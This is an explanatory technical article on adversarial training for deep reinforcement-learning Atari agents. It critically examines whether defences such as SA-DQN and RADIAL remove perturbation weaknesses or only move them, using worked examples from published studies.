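# Adversarial Training That Moves an Agent's Weaknesses Instead of Removing Them

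## Adversarial training, and what it means for a weakness to move

Adversarial training is a method for making machine-learning systems resistant to hostile inputs. Developers alter training inputs so that the system gets them wrong, then train it to answer them correctly. Researchers first developed the method mainly for image classifiers and have since applied it to agents, which are systems that observe a situation and act in it, such as those that play video games or browse the web for a user.

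A system with adversarial training often withstands the alterations it was trained on but fails under others. A more surprising claim is that the training can make some of those other failures worse. Korkmaz (2021), in *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies*, compared Atari agents with and without adversarial training and concluded that the training had removed their sensitivity to some features of the screen and created sensitivity to others. If so, the defence has moved the weakness, and a test that covers only the old weakness will show an improvement without detecting the new one.

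### How an agent chooses, and how a small change misleads it

Reinforcement-learning researchers model an agent's task as a Markov decision process. At each step, the agent takes an action a in state s and receives a reward, and the environment moves to a next state with probabilities that depend only on s and a. In an Atari game, the state is roughly the picture on the screen, and the reward is the change in score. The agent's policy is the rule that turns observations into actions.

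A good policy collects a large return, which is the sum of all future rewards, with each reward multiplied by a factor γ, just below 1, for every step of delay. At γ = 0.99, a point scored a hundred steps from now counts for about 0.37. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) define Q(s,a) in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* as the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the policy from then on. An agent that knows Q can choose the action with the highest value. If Q(s, up) is 5.0 and Q(s, down) is 4.0, it moves the paddle up.

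A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates these values with a neural network. Training moves Q(s,a) towards the reward just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state. Most of the Atari studies use double DQN (DDQN), a variant in which a second network supplies the target values to reduce overestimation.

Only the order of the Q-values matters when the agent acts. A change to the picture that lowers "up" from 5.0 to 4.5 and raises "down" from 4.0 to 4.6 reverses the action, even though neither value changes much. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020), an ordinary DQN agent won Pong by the maximum margin of 21 points, but lost by 21 when an attacker could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of its range, a single grey level. The attacker changes only what the agent observes, and the game continues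 from the true state.

Such a change is called a perturbation. It is usually small and should not change the right answer or action. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) formalizes this requirement by keeping only altered states in which the best action, according to the true optimal Q-function, is the same as in the original state. Without some such condition, a changed action would not prove a weakness, since the agent might be right to change it.

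### Size and spatial frequency

To say that a perturbation is small, one needs a measure of size. Write the perturbation as a list δ with one number per pixel. The usual measures are the ℓp norms, which Carlini and Wagner (2016) set out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|^p + |δ₂|^p + … + |δₙ|^p)^(1/p)

The perturbation (0.3, −0.4, 0) to a three-pixel image has an ℓ1 norm of 0.7, the sum of the absolute changes. Its ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance, √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5. Its ℓ∞ norm is the largest single change, 0.4.

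Which of two perturbations is larger can depend on the norm. Changing all three pixels by 0.2 gives an ℓ1 norm of 0.6 and an ℓ∞ norm of 0.2. Changing one pixel by 0.5 gives 0.5 in both norms, so it is smaller by ℓ1 but larger by ℓ∞. The Atari defences mostly use ℓ∞ with a budget of 1/255, which lets an attacker change every pixel by at most one grey level. Rotating the picture by two degrees looks harmless to a person, but it far exceeds that budget because it swaps dark pixels for bright ones along edges. Carlini and Wagner acknowledge that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

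Perturbations also differ in spatial frequency, which is how quickly brightness varies from place to place. Adding the same amount to every pixel has frequency zero, a slow fade from left to right has a low frequency, and pixel-by-pixel noise is mostly high-frequency. A Fourier transform splits an image into waves of different frequencies, and the image's spectrum records how much each contributes. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (Korkmaz, 2023) classifies changes to the game screen's brightness and contrast as low-frequency, compression artefacts as high-frequency, and shifts of perspective as affecting both ends of the spectrum. The classification is rough for contrast, because multiplying every pixel by a constant adds a scaled copy of the picture, which has all the frequencies the picture has.

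A perturbation's size and spatial frequency are independent. Adding 1/255 to every pixel and adding a checkerboard of +1/255 and −1/255 produce perturbations with the same ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms but at opposite ends of the frequency spectrum. An agent's weakness can therefore move from one pattern to another within the same ℓ∞ budget, and a score that reports only the budget will not show the change.

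A perturbation family is a set of perturbations of one kind, up to a given size, such as all changes of at most 1/255 per pixel or all rotations of up to two degrees. Sensitivity is how much the output or the score changes when the input changes in a given feature or direction.

### Attacks, and training as a min-max problem

Two attacks recur in this literature. Projected gradient descent (PGD) measures how much damage a fixed budget can do. It takes repeated small steps in the direction that most increases the system's error, and after each step pulls the result back inside the budget. The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the output. For a Q-network, it looks for the nearest picture in which a different action has the highest value, which gives both the distance to the nearest failure and its direction.

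Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that most later work uses:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here θ stands for the network's weights, x for an input with correct answer y, L for the loss (a number that grows with the error), E for the average over the data, and S for the set of allowed perturbations. For each input, the inner step finds the perturbation in S that increases the loss most. The outer step adjusts the weights to reduce the average of these worst losses. Standard training omits the inner step.

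Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a large network, so Mądry and colleagues approximate it with PGD at every training step. The network's robustness depends heavily on the quality of that search. When they instead trained with a one-step attack with a large budget, the network learned to handle the narrow set of examples that attack produces but showed no robustness to PGD, although both attacks drew on the same set S.

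With the stronger search, adversarial training helped, but only partly. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, the defended network classified 87.3% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for a network of the same type with standard training. Under a 20-step PGD attack that changed each pixel by up to 8 grey levels, the defended network's accuracy was 45.8%.

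The min-max form is appealing because a low inner maximum guarantees that no perturbation in S, the trained-against set, can do much harm. The guarantee does not cover held-out perturbations, which are those outside S. Mądry and colleagues trained a network for handwritten digits with a budget of 0.3 and saw its accuracy drop sharply just beyond that figure. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) otherwise approved of this defence, but noted that training on ℓ∞ perturbations alone gives only limited robustness under other distance measures.

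### Two defences for game-playing agents

Adversarial training had to be adapted for agents because a classifier's training data include the right answers, but nobody supplies the right action for each frame of a game. Zhang and colleagues got poor results when they simply mixed attacked frames into training. In Pong, the resulting agent averaged 10.1 points without an attack and still lost by 21 with one.

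They therefore took the agent's own choice on the clean picture as the right answer and penalised any perturbation that could overturn it. If a is the action that the agent prefers in state s, and B(s) is the set of allowed perturbed versions of s, the penalty for that state is

max { max over s′ in B(s) and b ≠ a of [ Q(s′,b) − Q(s′,a) ], −c }

where c is a small positive constant. Take the Pong example again. In the worst perturbed picture "down" has the value 4.6 and "up" 4.5, so the penalty is 0.1. Suppose that training changes those values to 4.4 and 4.8. The difference is now −0.4. With c = 0.3 the penalty stops at −0.3, and the training has no reason to widen the gap further. The penalty grows, in short, as a perturbed state makes another action look better than the original one. Zhang and colleagues add it to the ordinary DQN loss and call the method SA-DQN, for "state-adversarial";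 Korkmaz's studies call it SA-DDQN, after the double network that it runs on.

The penalty trains the agent to keep its choices stable whether or not they are good. If the agent picks the wrong action on the clean picture, it is trained to pick the same wrong action on perturbed versions of that picture.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which replaces the search for a worst perturbation with bounds that hold for all perturbations within a budget. It computes these bounds with interval arithmetic. Suppose a one-layer network computes Q(s, up) = 2x₁ − x₂ from two pixels with values 0.5 and 0.2, and the budget lets each pixel change by up to 0.1. Then x₁ lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3, so Q must lie between 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 1.2 − 0.1 = 1.1. A deep network needs the same calculation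 at each layer, and the intervals widen from layer to layer because the arithmetic allows combinations of values that no single picture could produce.

RADIAL then penalises overlap between the interval of the chosen action a and the interval of each alternative b. For each b the penalty is

[ Q(s,a) − Q(s,b) ] × max { 0, upper bound of Q(s,b) − lower bound of Q(s,a) + η }

The first bracket counts as zero if b has the higher value, and the safety margin η is half of that bracket. Let "up" have a value of 5.0 with bounds of 4.5 and 5.5, and "down" a value of 3.0 with bounds of 2.4 and 3.6. The bracket is 2, the margin is 1, and the penalty is 2 × (3.6 − 4.5 + 1) = 0.2. If "down" instead had a value of 4.9 with bounds of 4.3 and 5.5, the overlap term would be about ten times as large, but the bracket would be only 0.1. The penalty would then be about 0.1, which is appropriate because swapping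 one good action for another does little harm.

Both defences work at the attack budget used in training, which was 1/255 for the agents here. In RoadRunner, Oikarinen and colleagues report that a PGD attack of that size cut a standard DQN agent's score from 43,390 points to zero, while the SA-DQN agent kept 44,300 of its 45,870 points and the RADIAL agent 44,445 of 44,495. When the same kind of attack was increased to 5/255, the SA-DQN agent scored 3,350 and the RADIAL agent 23,820.

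### What a certificate covers

Bounds of this type also yield certificates. For a given state s, they give an upper limit on how far each other action's value can exceed that of the chosen action, over every picture in B(s). If the limit is zero or less for every alternative, no perturbation in B(s) can change the action in that state. This certificate is a proof, but it covers only that state, that set of perturbations and that network.

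Zhang and colleagues measured the share of the agent's actions during test games that had such a certificate at 1/255. For the version trained with bounds, it was 100% in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% in BankHeist and 47.5% in RoadRunner. For a version trained with PGD, it was zero in all four games, even though that agent still won Pong by 21 points under attack. A missing certificate may mean a real weakness, or only that the bounds were too loose to prove anything.

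Extending the guarantee from single actions to a whole game is harder. Once some states lack a certificate, the number of possible games to check grows exponentially. Even in Pong, where every action had a certificate, the proof covered only the starting conditions tested. Oikarinen and colleagues consider the common term "certified defense" misleading and avoid it, because the method guarantees nothing about unchecked data.

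These limits bear on Korkmaz's 2021 claim to have overcome the certified defence with Carlini-Wagner perturbations below 1/255 that changed the actions of SA-DDQN agents. Such a change cannot happen at a state with a valid certificate. In RoadRunner there is no conflict, because more than half of the actions had no certificate. The claim is harder to reconcile with the results for Freeway, where Zhang and colleagues certified every action in their test games. A successful perturbation there would need a state outside those games, or a network other than the one they certified.

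### Robust and non-robust features

A common explanation for why such small changes can affect a trained network starts from the features it learns. A feature here is any pattern in the input that helps predict the right answer. It is robust to a family of perturbations if it still helps after the worst perturbation in that family. A non-robust feature helps prediction in the training data, but a small perturbation can make it indicate the wrong answer.

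In a Pong-like game, the ball might be much brighter than the background, while a faint flicker of ±0.0015 in one corner happens to show whether the ball is about to rise or fall. Both patterns predict the better action, so an agent trained in the standard way will use both. An attacker with a budget of 1/255, about 0.0039, can flip the flicker from +0.0015 to −0.0015, a change of only 0.003, but cannot hide the ball. For this family of perturbations, the flicker is therefore non-robust and the ball is robust.

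Suppose the attacker instead shifts the whole picture by two pixels. The flicker survives if it covers a wide enough patch, but the ball's exact height, which the agent relies on to place its paddle, is now wrong. No feature is robust in general, so a defence that teaches an agent to rely on different features may leave it better off against one family of attacks and worse off against another.

### What can remain after training

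Here, a "defended" agent is one that had adversarial training, and an "undefended" agent is one that did not. If a defended agent does well against the attack used in its training, and somebody then finds a perturbation that breaks it, several different histories could explain the result.

A weakness present after adversarial training may be a coverage gap, meaning that it involves held-out perturbations and the training left it unchanged. It may be a relocation, in which the agent becomes less sensitive to the perturbations it was trained against but more sensitive to some held-out ones than it was without the defense. Or it may be hidden by gradient masking, where the agent only appears robust because the attack cannot find a weakness that is still there. True removal would leave no such weakness, but a finite set of tests cannot prove that none remains.

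The scores below are invented to show the pattern each history would produce. They run from 0 to 100, and each cell gives the undefended system's score, then the defended system's. An adaptive attack is one designed or trained against the particular defended system.

| Invented example | Trained-against perturbations, ordinary attack | Trained-against perturbations, adaptive attack | Held-out perturbations |
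|---|---|---|---|
| True removal | 10 → 90 | 10 → 88 | 40 → 88 |
| Coverage gap | 10 → 90 | 10 → 88 | 40 → 40 |
| Relocation | 10 → 90 | 10 → 88 | 80 → 40 |
| Gradient masking | 10 → 90 | 10 → 12 | 40 → 40 |

The defended scores are 90, 88 and 40 for both the coverage gap and the relocation, so running more attacks on the defended system cannot distinguish the two. Distinguishing them requires a comparison with a matched undefended system. If a paper shows that a rotation, for example, breaks a defended agent but reports no undefended score, it has found a weakness but given no evidence that the weakness moved.

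Saying that a weakness has moved also implies that the agent has become more sensitive to some kind of perturbation, not just that a different kind now affects it most. Suppose that training cuts an agent's sensitivity to pixel noise to a tenth of its original level and its sensitivity to brightness to half. The smallest perturbation that makes the agent fail may now be a change in brightness where it used to be noise, and a picture of it will look quite different. But both sensitivities fell, so the picture alone can't establish that the weakness moved.

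Gradient masking has misled researchers for years. Attacks such as PGD follow the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) describes a defence as masking its gradients if that direction does not usefully point towards the nearest adversarial example. Defensive distillation, which retrains a network on the softened outputs of an earlier one, had cut the success of existing attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but Carlini and Wagner built new attacks that succeeded every time. Two years later Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single conference and found that seven relied on masking. They broke six of those completely and the seventh in part. They judged that PGD-based adversarial training does not rely on masking. This is some reassurance for the studies of moving weaknesses, but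 it may not hold for every agent trained by a related method.

Gradient masking can make a weakness look as if it has moved. If gradient attacks fail on the defended system but a simple rotation succeeds, the weakness seems to have shifted from pixel changes to geometric ones, though the system may still be just as vulnerable to pixel changes that the gradient attacks failed to find. The table includes an adaptive-attack column for this reason, and researchers have several other checks for masking.

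A matched undefended system should share the defended one's architecture, learning algorithm and amount of training, because each of these affects robustness by itself. Under a PGD attack of 1/255 in BankHeist, Oikarinen and colleagues' standard DQN agent scored 29.5, and their agent trained with another standard algorithm, A3C, scored 1,102.5, though neither had any adversarial training. They attributed the difference to a slightly different network and the greater randomness of A3C training. Anyone who compared a defended DQN agent with an undefended A3C agent would mistake that gap for an effect of the defence.

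Comparisons also need to account for each agent's score on clean inputs. If a brightness change drops a defended agent from 60 to 40 and an undefended one from 90 to 50, the defended agent ends with the lower score but has lost a smaller share of its original score. Chance can affect comparisons too. In experiments on simulated robots, Zhang and colleagues found that repeated runs of the same algorithm could differ widely, and they trained at least fifteen agents per setting with one of their methods before comparing results.

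## Maps of what defended Atari agents respond to

Korkmaz based the 2021 claim about moving weaknesses on pairs of agents. In each game, one agent was trained with standard DDQN and the other with SA-DDQN, the state-adversarial defence. Korkmaz looked for changes to the picture that could alter each agent's decision, rather than comparing the agents' scores under attack. These changes differed between the two agents in both frequency and position on the screen. That difference does not necessarily mean that the defended agent became more sensitive to any change.

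### The spectrum of the smallest misleading change

Korkmaz ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on both kinds of agent in RoadRunner, BankHeist and Freeway, and took the Fourier transform of each perturbation that changed the agent's preferred action within the budget of 1/255. For each frequency f, Korkmaz summed the energy of all waves whose maximum spatial frequency is f, then averaged the sums over the perturbations.

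In all three games, the perturbations for the defended agents had more of their energy at low frequencies. Korkmaz infers that defended agents "may be more sensitive towards low frequency perturbations". In the 2023 paper, Korkmaz writes less cautiously that training against high-frequency changes makes agents more vulnerable to changes in another frequency band.

The caution was justified, as a little algebra shows. Near a given picture, treat the preferred action's lead over its rival as a linear function of the pixels, with current size m and gradient g. The shortest perturbation that removes the lead is

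δ = −m g / ‖g‖²

The shortest perturbation's spectrum has the same shape as the spectrum of g, but its length is m/‖g‖, which grows as the agent becomes less sensitive. Suppose an undefended agent has a lead of 1, a slope of 1 along a low-frequency wave and a slope of 3 along a high-frequency one. Ignoring signs, the shortest perturbation has amplitudes of 0.1 and 0.3, so the high frequency has 90% of the energy. If training cuts the slopes to 0.5 and 0.25 and the lead stays at 1, the amplitudes become 1.6 and 0.8, and the low frequency has 80% of the energy. The spectrum has moved to low frequencies although the agent's sensitivity there has halved. Absolute energies would be even more misleading, since the low-frequency energy rises from 0.01 to 2.56 because the agent has become harder to fool.

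The spectra therefore show which kind of change can now cause a wrong action with the smallest perturbation. To show that low-frequency sensitivity had risen, Korkmaz would have had to restrict the attack to low frequencies and find that a smaller change caused a wrong action in the defended agent than in the undefended one.

### How an attack can succeed inside a certified budget

Korkmaz treats certification as a property of the algorithm when claiming that these perturbations overcome the certified defence. But the agents that Zhang and colleagues trained with PGD had no certified actions. Korkmaz does not say whether the 2021 agents came from the PGD version or the version trained with bounds, or how many of their actions had certificates.

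In an outside test of the same defence, *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) found no such weakness in BankHeist. It ran six attacks at 1/255 on the trained agents that Zhang and colleagues had released. The average score stayed between 1,233 and 1,237 points, compared with 1,237 without an attack.

Both findings can be right. Even with bounds, Zhang and colleagues could not certify every action in BankHeist, and an occasional changed action need not lower the score. Korkmaz may also have trained a different network. The released agents take a single frame as input, which is simpler than the usual stack of four.

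If attacks on defended agents rarely succeed, that also affects the spectra, because Korkmaz's average includes only perturbations that worked within the budget. Those perturbations could come from almost every state for an undefended agent, but from only a small set of unusual states for a well-defended one. Part of the difference between the two spectra might then come from which states were included.

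### Blacking out one pixel at a time

Korkmaz's second method, KMAP, dispenses with the attack. It sets one pixel of the picture to zero, checks which action the agent now prefers, and records how much worse that action is according to the agent's own values for the original picture:

K(i,j) = Q(s, a\*) − Q(s, b), where b = argmax over a of Q(Z_ij(s), a)

Here a\* is the preferred action in state s, and Z_ij(s) is the same picture with pixel (i,j) set to zero. If "up" has a value of 5.0 and "down" 4.0, and setting a pixel to zero makes the agent choose "down", that pixel gets a score of 1.0. The algorithm repeats this for every pixel of the 84 × 84 picture and accumulates the results in a heat map.

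In RoadRunner, the undefended agent's sensitive pixels lay along several rows in a part of the screen that the player's character cannot enter. The defended agent's sensitive pixels lay in one column elsewhere. In Freeway, the undefended agent was sensitive in the area where it plays, while the defended agent's map showed a regular grid. Korkmaz hypothesises from the Freeway maps that adversarial training separates an agent's vulnerability from the features that matter to the task. The RoadRunner result doesn't fit this hypothesis well, because the undefended agent was already sensitive to an irrelevant part of the screen.

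In BankHeist, by contrast, the two agents had similar small patches of sensitivity, a few pixels apart, in the area that Korkmaz identifies with the fuel gauge. Korkmaz takes this as a vulnerability that survived the training. It may not be a vulnerability, since the player loses a life when the fuel runs out and a good agent ought to respond to the gauge.

To compare the maps numerically, Korkmaz divides the ℓ1 norm of each by its ℓ2 norm:

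S(K) = ‖K‖1 / ‖K‖2

If k pixels have the same score and all the others have zero, S equals √k. Squaring S therefore gives an equivalent number of equally sensitive pixels, which is easier to picture than the ratio.

| Game | Undefended: S (equivalent pixels) | Defended: S (equivalent pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 (2,887) | 20.5 (419) |
| BankHeist | 38.4 (1,475) | 4.9 (24) |
| RoadRunner | 33.1 (1,099) | 11.3 (128) |
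| Pong | 49.8 (2,480) | 1.95 (4) |

The drop in S is large in every game, and in Pong the defended agent's sensitivity shrinks to the equivalent of four pixels. But S measures how concentrated the sensitivity is. If 100 pixels score 1 each before training and only four of those score 1 afterwards, S falls from 10 to 2, though no pixel has become more sensitive and 96 have stopped mattering. A defence that worked perfectly on most of the screen would produce a similar drop. If the weaknesses had moved, some pixels would score higher for the defended agent than for the undefended one. The RoadRunner column suggests that some do, but S cannot confirm it.

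### What a KMAP score leaves out

A pixel gets a nonzero KMAP score only if blacking it out changes the agent's action. If blacking it out cuts the lead of "up" over "down" from 1.0 to 0.01, the pixel scores zero, the same as a pixel with no influence. An agent could therefore come close to error whichever pixel is blacked out and still have an almost empty map.

The size of the change also varies from pixel to pixel. Setting a pixel to zero changes it by its own brightness, so a pixel at 200 moves by 200 grey levels, and one that is already black does not change and must score zero. Most of these changes far exceed SA-DDQN's training budget of one grey level, so they are held-out perturbations for that agent. KMAP is therefore a reasonable way to look for relocated weaknesses, but a high score is not evidence that the agent fails against the changes its training covered.

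The scores also depend on the accuracy of the agent's Q-values, and Korkmaz's later work casts doubt on that for defended agents. In *How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2026) made agents take either their second-ranked or their last-ranked action in a random share of states. If the Q-values are accurate, the loss of points, averaged over all shares from none to every state, should be greater for the last-ranked action. In BankHeist, undefended agents lost 0.398 on a scale from 0 to 1 with the last-ranked action and 0.191 with the second-ranked. Defended agents lost less with the last-ranked action (0.311) than with the second-ranked (0.449). The order was also reversed for defended agents in RoadRunner and Freeway. The defended agents assigned higher values to their best actions than the undefended agents did, although both scored about the same in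 the game.

Korkmaz (2021), in *Inaccuracy of State-Action Value Function For Non-Optimal Actions*, had already reported that SA-DDQN agents lose more than undefended ones from taking their second-ranked action, and suggested that this is because the penalty prioritises keeping the top action on top over keeping values accurate. Korkmaz, in *Supplementary Material of How to Lose Inherent Counterfactuality in Reinforcement Learning*, found similar distortions in agents trained with RADIAL, another defence.

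KMAP subtracts the value of a lower-ranked action from the value of the best one. If a defended agent's values for lower-ranked actions are only weakly related to the points at stake, the brightness of its heat map is too. The location of the nonzero pixels is more reliable because it depends only on whether the preferred action changed.

This dependence on scale badly distorts a second summary statistic in the 2021 paper. Korkmaz passes each map through a softmax, which turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the weights to measure how widely the sensitivity is spread. Like S, the exponential of this entropy is an equivalent number of pixels. It is about one for the undefended agent in BankHeist, where S is 1,475, and about 5,250 for the defended agent in Pong, where S is four. The two statistics disagree about the same maps because the softmax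 depends on the absolute size of the scores. A map with the scores 1 and 0 has an entropy of 0.58, and one with the scores 10 and 0 has an entropy of 0.0005, though the pattern is identical. S is the better guide because it does not change when all the scores are multiplied by the same factor.

Korkmaz also tried a companion method, HMAP, which was meant to catch influences too weak to change the action. It turns the Q-values into action probabilities and measures the cross-entropy between the probabilities before and after the blackout:

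H(i,j) = −Σ over a of π(s,a) log π(Z_ij(s), a)

A pixel with no effect still scores the entropy of the agent's original probabilities, which is about 1.8 for six nearly equally likely actions. If blacking out a pixel typically adds only a few thousandths to that, every pixel has almost the same score. S then approaches its maximum, which for an 84 × 84 picture is √7056 = 84. Seven of the eight published values are 83.9999 or higher, and the defended Freeway agent has 83.92. HMAP in this form therefore gives almost no information about where an agent is sensitive, and Korkmaz accepts that KMAP is the better measure. Subtracting the original entropy from each score would have isolated each pixel's own effect.

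Similar doubts apply to saliency maps in general, which highlight the parts of an input that influenced a decision. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, reviewed how researchers use these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They recommend treating the maps as a source of hypotheses. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the usual practice as making maps for one trained agent in a few states and interpreting them by eye.

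Huber, Limmer and André (2021) used two better checks in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*. They tested whether a map depends on what the network has learned, and whether degrading the input according to the map affects the agent as it should. Korkmaz did not report either check. Huber et al. also point out that a Q-value mixes the value of the situation with the value of the action. KMAP handles this problem well because it subtracts two Q-values for the same picture, which cancels out whatever the situation contributes.

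### One direction for a whole game

KMAP treats pixels separately, but an attacker can change thousands of them together. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) introduced RA-NLD ("robustness analysis via non-Lipschitz directions"), which looks for a pattern across the whole picture that the agent is sensitive to in many states. A function is Lipschitz if its slope never exceeds some fixed limit, so a non-Lipschitz direction is, loosely, one in which a small step greatly changes the agent's preferences.

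The calculation begins with the action a\* that the agent prefers in a state s. Korkmaz converts the Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and defines a loss that grows as a\* becomes less probable in a nearby picture s′:

J(s, s′) = −log π(s′, a\*)

The gradient of J with respect to s′, taken at s′ = s, has one number per pixel and gives the direction in which a\* loses probability fastest. The gradient is g₁ for the first state of the game, g₂ for the second, and so on up to gₙ.

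Simply averaging these gradients would not work, because opposite ones would cancel. Korkmaz instead averages their outer products:

L = (1/n) Σ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

For any direction z of length 1, zᵀLz is the average squared slope of the loss along z. This average is largest along the eigenvector of L with the largest eigenvalue. Korkmaz calls this eigenvector the principal non-Lipschitz direction, G, and displays it as an image.

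For example, with two pixels, if the gradients in two states are (3, 1) and (3, −1), then L has 9 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The top eigenvector is (1, 0), which means the agent is consistently sensitive to the first pixel. Reversing the sign of either gradient would leave L unchanged.

To compare two sets of states, S and S′, Korkmaz defines the feature correlation quotient:

Λ(S′, S) = G′ᵀ L G′ / Gᵀ L G

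L and G come from S, and G′ is the principal direction for S′. The quotient measures how sensitive the agent is in S along G′, relative to its maximum sensitivity in S. It is 1 if G and G′ match. In the two-pixel example, a G′ of (0.6, 0.8) gives (0.36 × 9 + 0.64 × 1)/9, or about 0.43.

Korkmaz first compared two ordinary runs of the same agent, to find out how much the quotient drops through chance alone, and then altered what the agent saw:

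| Game | Second ordinary run | Carlini-Wagner attack | Rotated picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.992 | 0.950 | 0.138 |
| BankHeist | 0.836 | 0.284 | 0.295 |
| RoadRunner | 0.765 | 0.162 | 0.335 |
| Pong | 0.493 | 0.041 | 0.136 |

An agent's main direction of sensitivity evidently depends on what it is looking at. In Freeway, this direction barely changes under a Carlini-Wagner attack but changes almost completely when the picture rotates. A map from a defended agent's normal play may therefore be a poor guide to its weaknesses under altered conditions. In Pong, the direction is unstable even between two ordinary runs, so two agents' maps are likely to differ somewhat anyway.

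Korkmaz then drew the principal directions of SA-DDQN agents in all four games. They were more tightly concentrated than those of undefended agents and lay in different parts of the picture, which Korkmaz describes as "disjoint" patterns. Of the results from these maps, this one comes closest to showing that a weakness has moved, but it rests on visual comparison. The tabulated quotients compare ordinary frames with altered ones, and Korkmaz reports no quotient comparing a defended agent with an undefended one.

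The pictures also don't show how sensitive an agent is. G always has length 1, so an agent with tiny gradients and an agent with huge ones can produce equally vivid images. The largest eigenvalue of L would measure this sensitivity, but Korkmaz does not report it.

### Jumps from one moment to the next

The 2024 paper also tracks sensitivity over time, measured as the squared length of the gradient in each state, for RoadRunner, Pong and Freeway. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the defended agent's values varied much more than the undefended agent's. Korkmaz concludes that adversarial training introduces moments of extreme instability. If so, a defended agent could look safe on average and still be easy to mislead at particular moments, which an attacker could wait for.

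The gradient of J, however, reflects more than the slope of the Q-values. Written out for a softmax with temperature T, it is

∇J = (1/T) Σ over b ≠ a\* of π(s,b) [∇Q(s,b) − ∇Q(s,a\*)]

Each difference in slopes is multiplied by the probability of the rival action b, which shrinks rapidly as the lead of a\* grows. With two actions and T = 1, the rival's probability is 0.27 when the lead is 1 and 0.018 when the lead is 4, so the squared gradient would differ between these two states by a factor of more than 200 even if the slopes were identical.

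Part of this is expected, since a narrow lead does make an action easier to overturn. But the effect is disproportionate, because in a linear approximation a lead four times as large requires a perturbation four times as long, not fifteen. SA-DDQN training acts directly on the leads and distorts the values of lower-ranked actions, and either effect could produce large jumps in this measure. Korkmaz could have checked the result by computing the smallest successful perturbation in each state and seeing whether its length varies as much.

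### Shared directions or separate ones

Korkmaz (2022), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, concluded that defended and undefended agents "share the exact same high-sensitivity directions". Two years later, Korkmaz reported nearly the opposite, describing the directions as disjoint.

To test transfer in that study, Korkmaz picked a random state from an undefended agent's game, computed an adversarial direction there, and added that fixed pattern to every frame another agent saw. The pattern was small enough that random noise of the same ℓ2 length did little harm. Korkmaz measured the effect as the share of points lost, with 0 for an undisturbed game and 1 for always choosing the worst action.

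| Defended agent | Random noise | Pattern from an undefended agent, same game | Pattern from an undefended agent, another game |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoadRunner | 0.023 | 0.397 | 0.546 |
| Pong | 0.019 | 1.000 | 0.659 |
| BankHeist | 0.061 | 0.758 | 0.241 |

A pattern computed for an undefended Pong agent gave the defended Pong agent the worst possible result. Even a pattern from CrazyClimber, a game about climbing a building, cut the defended RoadRunner agent's score by more than half. Korkmaz suspects that the games contain non-robust features that agents learn however they are trained.

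Tests on undefended agents support the idea that such a pattern acts as a feature. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions switched to one particular action, and in RoadRunner 28% switched to the two actions that send the character left. If the pattern merely disrupted the network, the wrong actions should be more varied.

These results can be consistent with the certificates that Zhang and colleagues obtained for every action of their Pong agent in test games. The certificates cover perturbations with a limit on the change to each pixel, whereas Korkmaz limits the ℓ2 length of the whole perturbation. Changing every pixel of an 84 × 84 picture by one grey level (1/255) gives an ℓ2 norm of 84/255, or about 0.33. A perturbation of the same length spread evenly over 100 pixels would change each of them by more than eight grey levels. Korkmaz chose a length at which random noise was harmless,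 so the patterns may well lie outside the set of perturbations used in training. In that case they expose a weakness to held-out perturbations.

It is less clear whether the defence created that weakness or failed to remove it. Undefended agents also lost points to fixed patterns from their own game, and the size of the loss depended on the attack that produced the pattern. With elastic-net attacks, which favour changes to fewer pixels, the undefended BankHeist agent lost 0.764, almost the same as the defended agent's 0.758. That would make the weakness a coverage gap. With Carlini-Wagner attacks, the undefended agent lost only 0.118, which would mean the defended agent was much more vulnerable. Korkmaz does not say which attack produced the patterns for the defended agents, so the BankHeist result fits either reading. In RoadRunner, the defended agent lost 0.397, less than the undefended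 agent lost under either attack (0.961 and 0.649), which suggests that the defence helped somewhat.

The disagreement between "exact same" and "disjoint" is mostly one of wording. Transfer shows that a direction harmful to one agent also harms another, but not that it is the worst direction for both. RA-NLD displays only each agent's worst direction. In the two-pixel example, the undefended agent has average squared slopes of 9 and 1. If a defended agent had average squared slopes of 2 and 4, the two agents' principal directions would be at right angles and their pictures would have nothing in common. Yet along the undefended agent's worst direction, the defended agent would still have half of its own maximum sensitivity, so an attack designed for the undefended agent would carry over to the defended one. Both of Korkmaz's findings can hold if training changes the order of an agent's weaknesses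 and leaves many of them in place, but not in the strong form in which the papers state them.

The two accounts of the frequency spectrum are harder to reconcile. The 2021 results showed that the smallest perturbations for defended agents were concentrated at low frequencies. In 2024, Korkmaz took the Fourier transform of the principal directions and found that the spectra were spread more evenly for defended agents than for undefended ones. The two results measure different things, since a minimal perturbation belongs to one state while G summarises many. Still, if defended agents were mainly sensitive to gradual changes across the image, one would expect to see that in G.

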